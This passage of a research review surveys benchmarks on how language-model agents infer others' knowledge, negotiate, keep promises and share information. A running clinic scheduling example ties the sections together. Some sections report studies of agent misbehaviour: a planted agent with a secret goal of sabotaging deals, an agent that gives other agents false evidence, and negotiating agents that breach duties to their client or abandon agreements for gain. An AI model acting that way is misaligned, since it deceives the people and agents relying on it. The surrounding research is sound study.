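- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which fits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has nothing else to go on, and the tailor can work this out.
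- If neither knows, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly all games of the first two kinds. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, did so in only about 20 to 30% of games. This is still better than guessing, since two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16 on average. The models usually failed because the player who knew more didn't allow for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew anything about the other, most models scored between 10 and 30% if prompted to think about the other player. Without that prompt, most scored almost zero, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble.

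The test used only ten sets of professions and words. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, which may have made the intended answers easier for it to find. Rocca and colleagues didn't test people, so it isn't clear how obvious "bicycle" is. The comparison between the three conditions is more convincing. Only the players' knowledge changes, so a model that always picks the word most closely associated with its own profession can't succeed in all three.

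### Reading the partner or reading the transcript

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model that seems to understand its partner has inferred what the partner wants or is only repeating what the partner said. They had agents from two model families negotiate in pairs over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each side had a private sheet that divided 100 points among the issues, so the researchers knew its true priorities but its partner did not.

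The researchers gave a model fixed transcripts of 160 completed negotiations and asked it about the negotiating partner. It identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the one issue on which both sides wanted the same thing only 36.9% of the time.

They then changed one thing at a time while keeping the evidence about the partner the same. When the reader model's own point sheet matched the partner's, the model named the partner's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time. With an opposed sheet, this fell to 51.6%. The transcript was identical, so the model was evidently projecting some of its own interests onto the partner. Rewriting the partner's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 percentage points, and describing the partner as senior or junior had no effect.

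The model also had to say what the partner believed to be the top priority of the model's side. Its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although those beliefs were correct 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents track the conversation much better than they track what the participants think.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. A single model answered all the questions for both sides, so when it predicted the partner's belief, it was predicting its own reading of the same transcript. Two different models might agree much less. The result does rule out the possibility that the model simply assumed the partner could see its true priority, because that assumption would have matched the partner's belief only 51.2% of the time. The projection result doesn't rely on a model predicting its own reading, though it too comes from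 one model and from two-party conversations.

### Models of minds or cues in the text

Some researchers take success on these tests as a sign that a model represents other people's minds. The evidence includes three findings: GPT-4o benefited from a record of others' beliefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose differently when only the players' knowledge changed, and Prakash and colleagues found a lookback mechanism inside three models.

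Others reply that cues in the text are enough for a model to succeed. People in FANToM announce that they are going for coffee and say when they are back, and the instructions in the word game state who knows what. A program could do well by assuming that people miss whatever is said between their goodbye and their next hello. FANToM itself accepts a principle from psychology that a simpler process should be preferred if it can explain success. De Haan and colleagues similarly argue that newer models find the solution more reliably, but without any fundamentally new way of reasoning about minds.

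Both sides can agree that the model works from text, and that people also rely on cues, such as an empty chair. They disagree about how the model uses a cue. It may go straight from a familiar cue to an answer, or it may use the cue to work out what Femi knows and then apply that to whatever comes up. These possibilities lead to different predictions when the cue is misleading about what Femi knows, which a tester can arrange with four versions of the meeting.

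| | Femi hears the new date | Femi misses the new date |
|---|---|---|
| Femi leaves the room | He goes to the front desk but listens in by phone | He takes a call in the corridor |
| Femi stays in his seat | He silences his phone | He plays a voicemail through his headset |

A model that assumes anyone who leaves doesn't know what was said will be right in the corridor and silenced-phone versions and wrong in the other two. The tester should ask several questions in each version, such as what date Femi will write on the door, whether Dalia needs to tell him anything, and what the assistant would say to him. A model that has worked out what he knows should give consistent answers, even when the signs of inattention are rare in published tests. Changing what the assistant has to gain from either date, as Li and colleagues changed the point sheets, would show whether it is projecting.

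A critic could still say that a model that passed all these tests had learned a more complicated set of cues. If the model's weights are available, the tester could check this by copying activations from the headset version into the version in which Femi silences his phone, then doing the same with activations from the corridor version. If the same small set of activations makes the model treat Femi as uninformed in both cases, the model has a common representation of his ignorance rather than a separate rule for each cue.

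## Tracking interests and agreements in negotiations

Everyone in Ruth's meeting wants the switch to go well, so an assistant that works out what Femi doesn't know can tell him. In a negotiation, people want partly different things. They may hide or exaggerate what matters to them, two parties may join forces against a third, and they all make promises that others later rely on. A negotiating agent therefore has to track what each party wants, which offers are still open, and which have become commitments.

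### A deal between three parties

In this invented example, the clinic's assistant negotiates with the software supplier and a pharmacy next door that will share the appointment system. They have to choose a date (the 18th or the 30th) and whether the supplier trains staff on site or online. The clinic wants the 18th, and the supplier wants to train online. The pharmacy asks for the 30th and on-site training without saying which matters more. In version A, the pharmacy cares mostly about the date, and in version B, mostly about the training. All three parties have to agree, and each refuses any deal worth less than 3 points to it.

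| Deal | Clinic | Supplier | Pharmacy in A | Pharmacy in B | Total in A | Total in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18th, online | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | refused | refused |
| 18th, on site | 7 | 3 | 2 | 8 | refused | 18 |
| 30th, online | 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 18 | refused |
| 30th, on site | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 16 |

The best joint deal is the 30th with online training in version A, and the 18th with on-site training in version B. A tester could make these a matched pair by having the pharmacist mention in A that her assistant is away until the 25th, and in B that nobody at the pharmacy has used such software. A negotiator that tracks the pharmacy's priority should change its proposal between versions, but not when the tester changes only how politely the pharmacist speaks.

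The pharmacy's priority also affects which party it should ally with. If two votes were enough, the clinic and the supplier could choose the 18th with online training, which gives each of them 7 points and the pharmacy nothing. To break up that alliance in A, an agent acting for the pharmacy should approach the supplier, which gets 7 points from online training on either date. In B it should approach the clinic, which gets 7 points from the 18th with either kind of training.

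The clinic's assistant will often be unsure which request matters more to the pharmacy. Suppose it has one proposal left, puts the probability of version A at p, and counts a failed negotiation as zero. Proposing the 30th with online training is worth 18p on average, because the pharmacy refuses it in B. Giving the pharmacy both things it asked for is worth 16 in either version, so the riskier proposal is better only if p is above 16/18, or about 0.89. Below that, the assistant should ask the pharmacist which matters more. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) estimates preferences by combining what the parties say with a Bayesian model. On a multi-party benchmark, this made the estimates more accurate and led to full agreement more often.

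### Why a good deal is weak evidence of tracking

An agent that always gives the pharmacy everything it asks for gets 16 of the 18 possible points in both versions, without identifying the pharmacy's priority.

Simple rules also reach agreement easily in published tests. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models bargain over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. It also tested a rule that moves 30% of the remaining distance towards its own limit with every offer, whatever the other side seems to want. The rule closed 99.9% of possible deals, slightly more than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. But it captured only 39% of the gap between the two sides' limits, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5 and 69% for Claude Opus 4.6.

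Agreement rates can also hide delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining in supply chains and found that 98.9% of negotiations ended in a deal. But after the researchers penalized delay, the agents achieved only 66.2% of the possible value, compared with 96.4% for a benchmark that bargains rationally.

A negotiator may get a high-value deal because its partner is compliant. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B negotiated the sale of a car, including its price, model and warranty. When the two sides wanted different options on terms like the model or the warranty, the buyer got its way in 63 to 91% of cases, and the seller didn't get a higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. A buyer could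 therefore do well here without understanding the seller.

A deal can also go against the agent's own instructions. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models that negotiated for a simulated client. In 30% of situations, the client tightened its limit partway through, so the agent had to stop using the old one. Across all the models, 48% of agreements broke at least one duty to the client. That figure also includes breaches such as revealing the client's limit, so it doesn't show how often models lost track of the new limit.

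### Knowing what others want without using it

Cosentino and colleagues also varied who received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored each side's outcome from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal).

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
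| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain. The agents had evidently taken in the information, because they usually named the other side's priorities correctly in their written reasoning. The sellers used it mainly to accommodate the buyer. Requiring both agents to state before each offer what they would give and what they wanted in return didn't help. Among informed agents, it raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13% to 20%.

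Stronger models can sometimes exploit what they know. When Zhang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.7 the counterpart's limit, urgency and bargaining stance, it did at least as well as their reference strategy. But giving it the correct probabilities of each closed only 1% of the gap. It apparently had trouble acting under uncertainty, which negotiators normally face. Bargaining over a single price is also simpler than trading ten terms against one another, so these results don't conflict with the car-sale results.

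The same gap between knowing and acting appears in larger groups. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail, but a deal needed only four votes, and each project had a deal that the other four could accept. After each negotiation, the agents scored their trust in one another, and only these scores carried over to the next.

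By the fifth project, honest agents gave the blocker the lowest trust score in 82.5 to 100% of assessments in the main setting, but having the scores didn't significantly raise the agreement rate. Sarker and colleagues then gave Grok 4.1 Fast the same scores with instructions on how to use them. In a setting with fewer hard bargainers, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0% with one method of scoring trust, and by 16.5 and 28 points with two other methods. When the instructions stayed the same but every score was fixed at 0.5, agreement was only 49.0%, so the agents needed both the scores and the instructions. In the main setting, the gains were much smaller and not significant. The instructions made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

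### Losing hold of an agreement

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested whether agents stick to what they have just agreed. Two agents share a limited supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each has private projects that turn particular combinations into points, for example 3 wood and 2 stone into 50 points. The agents can send up to five messages each, then buy resources without seeing each other's choice. If they overdraw, meaning their combined requests for any resource exceed the supply, both score zero for that round. Each game has four rounds.

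The researchers measured how compatible the two agents' goals were with the ratio

M / (V₁ + V₂),

where M is the highest joint reward and V₁ and V₂ are the most each agent could earn if it had the supply to itself. They used ratios of 0.5, 0.8 and 1. In some games the projects changed every round, and in some one agent's memory was reset every round. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in all combinations. Every model could solve every scenario alone when it saw both sides' projects, so a poor result had to come from the interaction.

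The models earned much more when they could send each other messages. Two copies of the same model playing with a ratio of 0.5 earned 18.0% of the best joint reward without messages and 63.2% with them. With fully compatible goals, they earned 56.8% without messages and 87.2% with them. Even with messages, 15.7% of all rounds ended in an overdraw, as did 24.7% of the rounds with a ratio of 0.5.

A model that labelled the transcripts marked 41.7% of overdrawn rounds as cases where an agent abandoned an apparent agreement. Yao and colleagues describe two versions of this. In "proposer amnesia", an agent proposes a split, then works out its purchase from scratch in its private notes without mentioning the proposal. In the other, an agent's partner accepts its plan, but the agent then finds a more profitable purchase and makes that instead.

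The score misses most abandoned agreements. The labelling model found an abandoned agreement in 492 of the 2,880 rounds, but only about 190 of those rounds ended in an overdraw. In the other 300 or so, the agents still got a result. The exact counts are uncertain because the labelling model agreed only moderately with people (kappa about 0.4 for most labels).

Yao and colleagues attribute these failures to a loss of common ground. This explanation fits proposer amnesia well, but an agent that switches to a more profitable purchase may remember the agreement and choose to break it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) has the same difficulty, because it extracts promises from players' messages and checks them against their next moves in the board game Diplomacy, where betrayal is a normal tactic. To separate forgetting from betrayal, a tester could ask the agent, just before it acts, what it agreed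 to. The tester could also put the agreement back into the agent's instructions and see whether the agent keeps it more often.

The agents were better at repairing obvious failures than mediocre results. After an overdraw, they almost never repeated the same purchases, and 83.3% of the next rounds earned points. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, but about 84% of all rounds avoided an overdraw. The result still suggests some repair, since overdraws were concentrated in the harder games. When a round earned points but could have gone better, the agents repeated the exact same purchases 29.2% of the time. They did so more often with the same partner (40.7%) than when one agent's memory was reset (15.9%), so a shared history sometimes led them to keep a poor arrangement.

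To find out how much of the problem came from hidden information, the researchers showed both agents all the projects at the start of 120 games with Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

| | Projects private | Projects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an overdraw | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of the best joint reward | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
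| Mediocre rounds repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Knowing each other's projects prevented some overdraws but hardly affected how often agents abandoned an agreement. So telling the clinic's assistant exactly what the pharmacy wants may not stop it from booking the wrong kind of training after a deal.

### Whether more turns help

More time to talk might help agents that lose track of agreements. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of extra turns in cooperative games where two players hold different information. In one game, a player describes a picture and the other has to find it among several. Each player had 128 tokens in total, and the pair had 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns in which to use them. Players could spread a two-turn exchange over sixteen turns, so extra turns should never hurt, and the chance to ask questions should help.

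With more turns, accuracy mostly stayed flat or fell for the five models tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. On questions about two images, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with sixteen when it wrote out its reasoning, but rose from 53.2% to 59.3% when it didn't. Every model got worse in the picture-finding games, largely because the players stopped too early. In one of these games, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its sixteen turns on average. Newer Gemini models showed similar trends.

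Scores did improve clearly with more turns in one game, where each player had a list of people and the two had to find the one person on both lists. But a program that proposed a random person each turn improved in much the same way, and with sixteen turns it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. More turns gave the players more guesses, so their scores could improve without either player building on what the other had said.

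People playing a similar picture game succeeded 86 to 91% of the time with about 60 words in total. They were speaking, had no word limit and chose among more pictures, so the comparison is rough. The results are consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that talking helps. Some exchange of information is clearly useful, but models may not use extra turns to check what they have understood.

### Remembering who can cancel a promise

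Some negotiations produce a series of commitments instead of one final deal. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents games of this kind, some of them built from a climate negotiation exercise. An agent in such a negotiation has to track each commitment and whether it still applies.

Suppose the clinic's assistant promises the pharmacist that it will book an on-site trainer once the date is final, and the supplier then says not to bother. The promise still stands, because by default only the pharmacist, or someone the pharmacist names, can cancel it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested such cases in scripted workplace chats where an assistant makes a colleague a conditional promise and someone later cancels the request. They kept the promise the same and varied who cancelled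 it and how.

Qwen3.5-9B often acknowledged a valid cancellation and then forgot it. It carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the promise's recipient directly told the assistant not to. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an unauthorised colleague tried to cancel it, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. Some of these promises were probably forgotten, since the two models also dropped 31% and 17%, respectively, of promises that nobody had cancelled. The test needs both valid and unauthorised cancellations because a program that always obeyed the last speaker would handle every valid one correctly.

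Telling the models who may cancel a promise almost entirely stopped gpt-6.1-sol from acting on cancellations by people without that authority. It did little for Qwen3.5-9B, which had registered the cancellation but lost track of it. When Qwen3.5-9B kept a written list of promises and their current status, the share of validly cancelled promises it carried out, including those cancelled by a named deputy, fell from 67% to 6%. However, without the rule about who may cancel, models often recorded invalid cancellations in their lists and then acted on them. Using both the list and the rule raised gpt-6-luna's accuracy to 83%, from 49% with the rule alone. Nobody has tried such a list in Yao and colleagues' game, where it might help with proposer amnesia.

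### A mediator among several parties

A mediator has to track every party's position without representing any party. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested AI mediators from Microsoft's research on six cases from Harvard Law School's negotiation training. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties, each with its own ranking of the options. In the main comparison, GPT-4.1 played the mediator, either with simple instructions or as a "socially intelligent" version that looked for problems such as misunderstandings and anger before deciding whether to speak.

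To measure consensus, another model reads each remark and updates the speaker's position on every topic it mentions. The model then scores each pair of parties from 0 to 1 on five kinds of agreement, such as whether they share a goal or accept the same terms. The group's consensus is the average score over all pairs and topics. The change in consensus is the average over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. Each figure in this table is that change in percentage points, averaged over 30 conversations.

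| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The socially intelligent mediator did best when the parties were competing or accommodating. When they avoided difficult topics, consensus rose more without a mediator. Liu and colleagues give no error ranges for these averages, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

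The paper measures delay from the start of a drop in consensus of more than 0.1 within ten turns until the mediator next speaks. With competing parties, the average delay was 15.98 for the simple mediator and 3.71 for the socially intelligent one. The unit is unclear because the paper defines the delay in turns but reports it in seconds. The socially intelligent mediator also spoke more often, and any mediator that speaks often will have short delays, even if it never detects a disagreement.

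In *Evaluating Proactive AI Mediators in Multi-Party Conversation with ProMediate*, a post on Microsoft's research blog, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues conclude that the socially intelligent mediator "acted sooner and hit the right moments". Their paper gives less support for the claim about timing than for the claim about speed. It compares the trend in consensus over the five turns before each intervention with the trend over the five turns after. With competing parties, the trend improved by 1.75 points after the simple mediator spoke and by only 0.59 after the socially intelligent one did. The researchers suggest that good mediation can bring hidden disagreements into the open before it resolves them. That is plausible, but badly timed interventions could produce the same numbers. Comparing the mediator with one that speaks equally often at random moments would show whether its timing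 matters.

Consensus also doesn't show whether a deal suits the parties. The clinic, the supplier and the pharmacy could agree completely on the 30th with on-site training and still miss a better deal. Since the researchers gave each party a ranking of the options, they could check the final terms against those rankings. They could then change one party's ranking to see whether the mediator steers the group toward different terms.

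## Passing and combining information between AI agents

Suppose the clinic has reached an agreement with the supplier and the pharmacy, and uses a group of AI agents to carry it out. A coordinator writes instructions for three others: one prepares the clinic's data, one deals with the supplier, and one will send reminders to patients. None of them sees everything, so what one agent learns reaches the others only if somebody passes it on.

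### The path of one fact

Femi tells the coordinator that the clinic keeps phone bookings in a separate file. For this fact to be useful, the coordinator has to include it in the data agent's instructions. The data agent has to tell the supplier agent that there are two files, and the supplier agent has to ask for both to be imported. The group's shared state, the record of facts and decisions it carries forward, also has to list both files, because the reminder agent will rely on that record next month.

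| Step | How the fact can get lost | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator writes instructions | The data agent never hears of the second file | Compare each agent's instructions with a list of what it needs |
| The data agent sends a message | The message omits the second file | Make every agent disclose all it knows and see whether results improve |
| The supplier agent uses the message | It asks for one file anyway | Confirm that it received every fact, then check its answer |
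| The group stores the result | The record lists only one file | Check every fact in the record, including those the current task didn't need |

Earlier work looked for such failures mostly in the transcripts of finished runs. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the best-known scheme, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It sorts 1,642 transcripts from seven systems into 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). These fall into three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes as faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of results. The transcripts came from agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that some of the failures, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Newer tests control who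 knows what from the start, which makes it easier to locate the step where a fact was lost.

### What the coordinator tells each agent

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can write the coordinator's instructions to the other agents. Each of its 110 scenarios lists two to six agents and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model has to give each agent exactly the pieces it needs for its job. One piece is a distractor, such as advice on writing prompts, that looks useful to the coordinator but doesn't help the other agents.

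In one version of each scenario, the model only lists which pieces of information go to which agent, and in the other it writes the actual instructions. A model that does well on the lists but badly on the instructions can identify what each agent needs but doesn't apply this when writing the instructions. A program scores the written instructions by looking for words and phrases that distinguish each piece from the others.

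The 33 commercial models passed 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 did best at 62.0%, followed by GPT-5.6-terra at 42.7%. Each attempt gave agents an average of 2.2 pieces of information they shouldn't have had, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5.5.

A model fails the whole scenario if it makes a single mistake, as with FANToM's strictest score. A scenario with four agents and ten pieces of information requires 40 decisions, so a model that got 96% of them right would pass about 20% of such scenarios.

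The scoring also treats an omission and an extra piece of information as equally bad, and nobody runs the agents to see what harm either does. At the clinic, leaving out the second file would lose bookings, while telling the data agent when staff training starts would waste a few words. Telling the reminder agent about the technician's operation would be worse, because that agent writes to patients. A tester should count omissions and leaks separately and decide in advance which ones matter.

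### Hidden profiles

Even with the right instructions, agents have to pool what they know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile, a task for studying this in groups of people. The facts that all members share favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. But in discussion, groups tend to mention and repeat what several members already know. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) recount in *Consilience* that this often reinforces the group's first preference.

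*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapted the idea for AI agents in the HiddenBench benchmark. In one task, four agents choose where people should go in an emergency. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. They also know that the school on North Hill lacks privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails there, so North Hill looks worst.

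Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two together rule out the tunnel. That leaves the driveway up North Hill. None of the four facts rules out an option on its own. The researchers don't tell the agents that their information differs.

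HiddenBench has 65 such tasks. The researchers tested 15 models in groups whose members all ran on the same model, and compared the groups with a single agent that had all the facts. They also gave three of the tasks to groups of people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Own facts only, before discussion | After discussion | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
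| GPT-4.1, same three tasks | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 |
| Average of 15 models, 65 tasks | 8 to 22 (range) | 30.1 | 80.7 |

The distance between the first and last columns is partly a product of how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them, and the researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it with all the facts and rarely without them. A more useful measure is how much of that distance discussion makes up:

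share recovered = (after discussion − before) / (all the facts − before).

This figure is 54% for people, 31% for GPT-4.1 on the same tasks, and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full set. People also fail to pool much of what they know. Models that did well alone didn't necessarily do well in a group. GPT-5 models did well when given all the facts, but after discussion they did hardly better than GPT-4.1 mini. All these models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may pool facts better.

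### Facts that nobody sends

A group can fail because its members don't share their facts or because they can't combine them. To separate the two, Li and colleagues added everything an agent knew to its first message. On 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could evidently combine the facts when they had them, so most of the failures came from facts that nobody had sent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's starting score was well below its 55.0% on the full benchmark, so these 18 tasks may have been unusually hard, but that can't explain such a large improvement.

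Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round helped less, raising accuracy to 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini. The summaries could only include information that agents had already shared. On the three tasks that people also did, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy from 23.3% to only 46.7%.

A short routine worked much better for GPT-4.1. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summed up the strongest evidence and remaining doubts. The routine raised accuracy on the 18 tasks to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Gemini had done almost as well with the summariser.

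The routine probably works better because each agent knows so little. In the emergency task an agent has eight facts, so two rounds could reveal up to half of them. An agent that has read the clinic's whole database would first have to recognise that the second file matters to someone else. Babu and colleagues use a controller that chooses after each message whether to challenge the leading answer, ask for clarification or look for new evidence. To find new evidence, it calls on the agent that has spoken least, on the assumption that this agent has the most left to share. Across 12 models, they report better results than with fixed speaking orders.

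### Messages that lose information

An agent can also report honestly and still leave out what the receiver needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities, but they can determine whether the order was filled correctly by exchanging the names of the connectors.

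The loss can be measured exactly. Let Y be the outcome, S what everybody knows, U all the agents' private evidence, and P the probabilities they report. Then

loss = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U),

where H is the uncertainty about Y that remains. For the connectors, the first term is one bit and the second is zero, so reporting probabilities loses everything that matters. In a longer version with 60 cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers. When a simple program forwarded the specifications instead, the model that read them got all 60 right. The two Qwen models tested had reported their probabilities exactly, so for them the loss came from the form of the message. Probabilities were enough in another task, where each agent had an independent sensor reading about the same machine.

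A bare recommendation can carry even less information than a probability, because an agent that says "go ahead" sends the same message whether it is 51% or 99% sure. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) analyses a puzzle in which two agents hold alternate pieces of evidence. Exchanging exact probabilities eventually combines all the pieces, but agents that exchange only their preferred actions can stop making progress after the first piece. In practice, the probabilities have to be reliable. When language models solved mazes together, their stated probabilities were often no more useful than recommended moves until the researchers corrected them for bias.

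This means that "There are two files, and I have checked one" is a better message from the clinic's data agent than "ready" or "90% ready", because it lets the supplier agent work out what to do.

### Facts that arrive but go unused

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data equally among 2 to 100 agents and tested whether they could solve problems such as finding the largest number or sorting a list. Each agent had to submit the complete answer. On average, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%.

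Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but often fail to combine the information they receive. Their logs only partly support this, because missing data was at least as common a problem as misused data. In 37.2% of the runs they classified, an agent submitted an answer before it had heard from enough of the others. One agent answered after contacting 28 of 100. In 28.6%, an agent had received all the data and still calculated wrongly, for instance submitting 619 instead of 620. Some runs fall into both categories.

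Scores also fell sharply as groups grew, although coordination is not the only reason. Larger groups had more data in total, and the score of a single GPT-OSS-120B agent given all of it fell from about 89% with two agents' worth of data to 14% with a hundred agents' worth.

Chu and Shen separate the two problems more cleanly by recording which facts reach the final reader. In one task, one agent holds a table of yes-or-no decisions and a second knows which entry they need. When messages had to be short, Qwen3.5-27B answered all 100 cases correctly if the second agent first asked for the entry, compared with 74 if the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit. Gemma-4-E4B did badly even when it could ask, because it left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges.

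In another version, a compact code let the whole table of 1,024 entries fit into one message. Qwen3.5-27B still answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly, but it got all 25 right when the researchers let it reason for longer. The remedy depends on which step failed. Gemma's agents needed to send the question, while Qwen needed to reason for longer about a complete message. These are small models on artificial tasks, but a tester could make the same comparison with any pipeline that logs its messages.

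### When one agent's report is false

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent passes on something false. In each of 120 stories, five agents see different parts of a series of moves and have to work out where an object ended up. Each story has one version in which all five are honest and another in which an agent that knows the final location gives false evidence about it. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 each played every story in both versions.

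A majority of the other four agents found the right location in 72.5% of the honest runs and 14.2% of the runs with a false witness. When groups failed in the runs with a false witness, about half settled on the false location and half reached no agreement. Part of the drop may come from losing a true account of the last move, since the false witness was chosen because it had seen that move. But honest agents also went on repeating the false account after the researchers removed the false witness from the discussion.

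### A right answer and a wrong record

Suppose Ruth asks the agents whether the clinic can switch on the 18th. They correctly answer yes, but their record lists only one file of bookings. Nobody notices the error, because the answer didn't depend on the number of files. Next month the reminder agent reads the record and leaves out everyone who booked by phone.

*Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an off-query failure and introduces a benchmark, OffQuery, to detect it. The benchmark has 1,310 patient cases and 93 disaster reports. The researchers split each case or report among several agents, so that one might have a patient's laboratory results and another the list of medicines. They also gave one agent false information that pointed to a wrong answer and added false statements to a description that all the agents could read.

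In the standard set-up, the agents share what they think is important and then revise their opinions over several rounds. A model reads the final opinions and names the unreliable agent. Another uses them to rewrite the shared description, and a third answers a multiple-choice question from the result. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on two sets of patient cases and one of disasters. Averaged over these 21 combinations, the systems

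- answered 64.7% of the questions correctly,
- scored 43.1% on rebuilding the shared record, and
- identified the unreliable agent in 14.3% of cases.

If one of n agents is unreliable, a random guess identifies it with probability 1/n. The patient cases average about 7.5 agents and the disasters about 5.6, so guessing would score roughly 13% and 18%, or 15% over all the combinations. The systems scored 14.3%, which is no better than chance.

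The models can spot a contradiction when they see the agents' original statements. A single model reading those statements named the unreliable agent 61 to 91% of the time. In the standard set-up, the model sees only opinions that the agents have revised after hearing one another. By then, several agents may have adopted the false claim, and the agent that started it may have dropped it. The discussion seems to remove the evidence of who said what, so a pipeline should keep the original messages.

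The score for the record also needs some interpretation. For each case it is

(true facts kept + false facts left out) / all facts checked.

The score gives credit for every false fact a record leaves out, so even a blank record would score above zero. The 43.1% therefore isn't the share of true facts that survived. The correct description scores about 88%, which is the practical maximum.

| What the agents received | Record, % | Question, % |
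|---|---|---|
| One model with all the correct facts | 88.2 | 94.3 |
| Correct facts, split among agents | 58.0 | 87.8 |
| Split, with one misled agent | 54.6 | 77.2 |
| Split, with a misleading shared description | 30.1 | 70.8 |
| Split, with both | 27.3 | 66.9 |

Splitting correct facts among the agents lowered scores by 30 points on the record but only about 6 on the question. A good part of the damage is therefore ordinary forgetting, which a tester should count separately from false facts that remain. The misleading description did more harm than the misled agent, but the researchers wrote the two kinds of false information differently, so the sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable.

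### Why the error stays hidden

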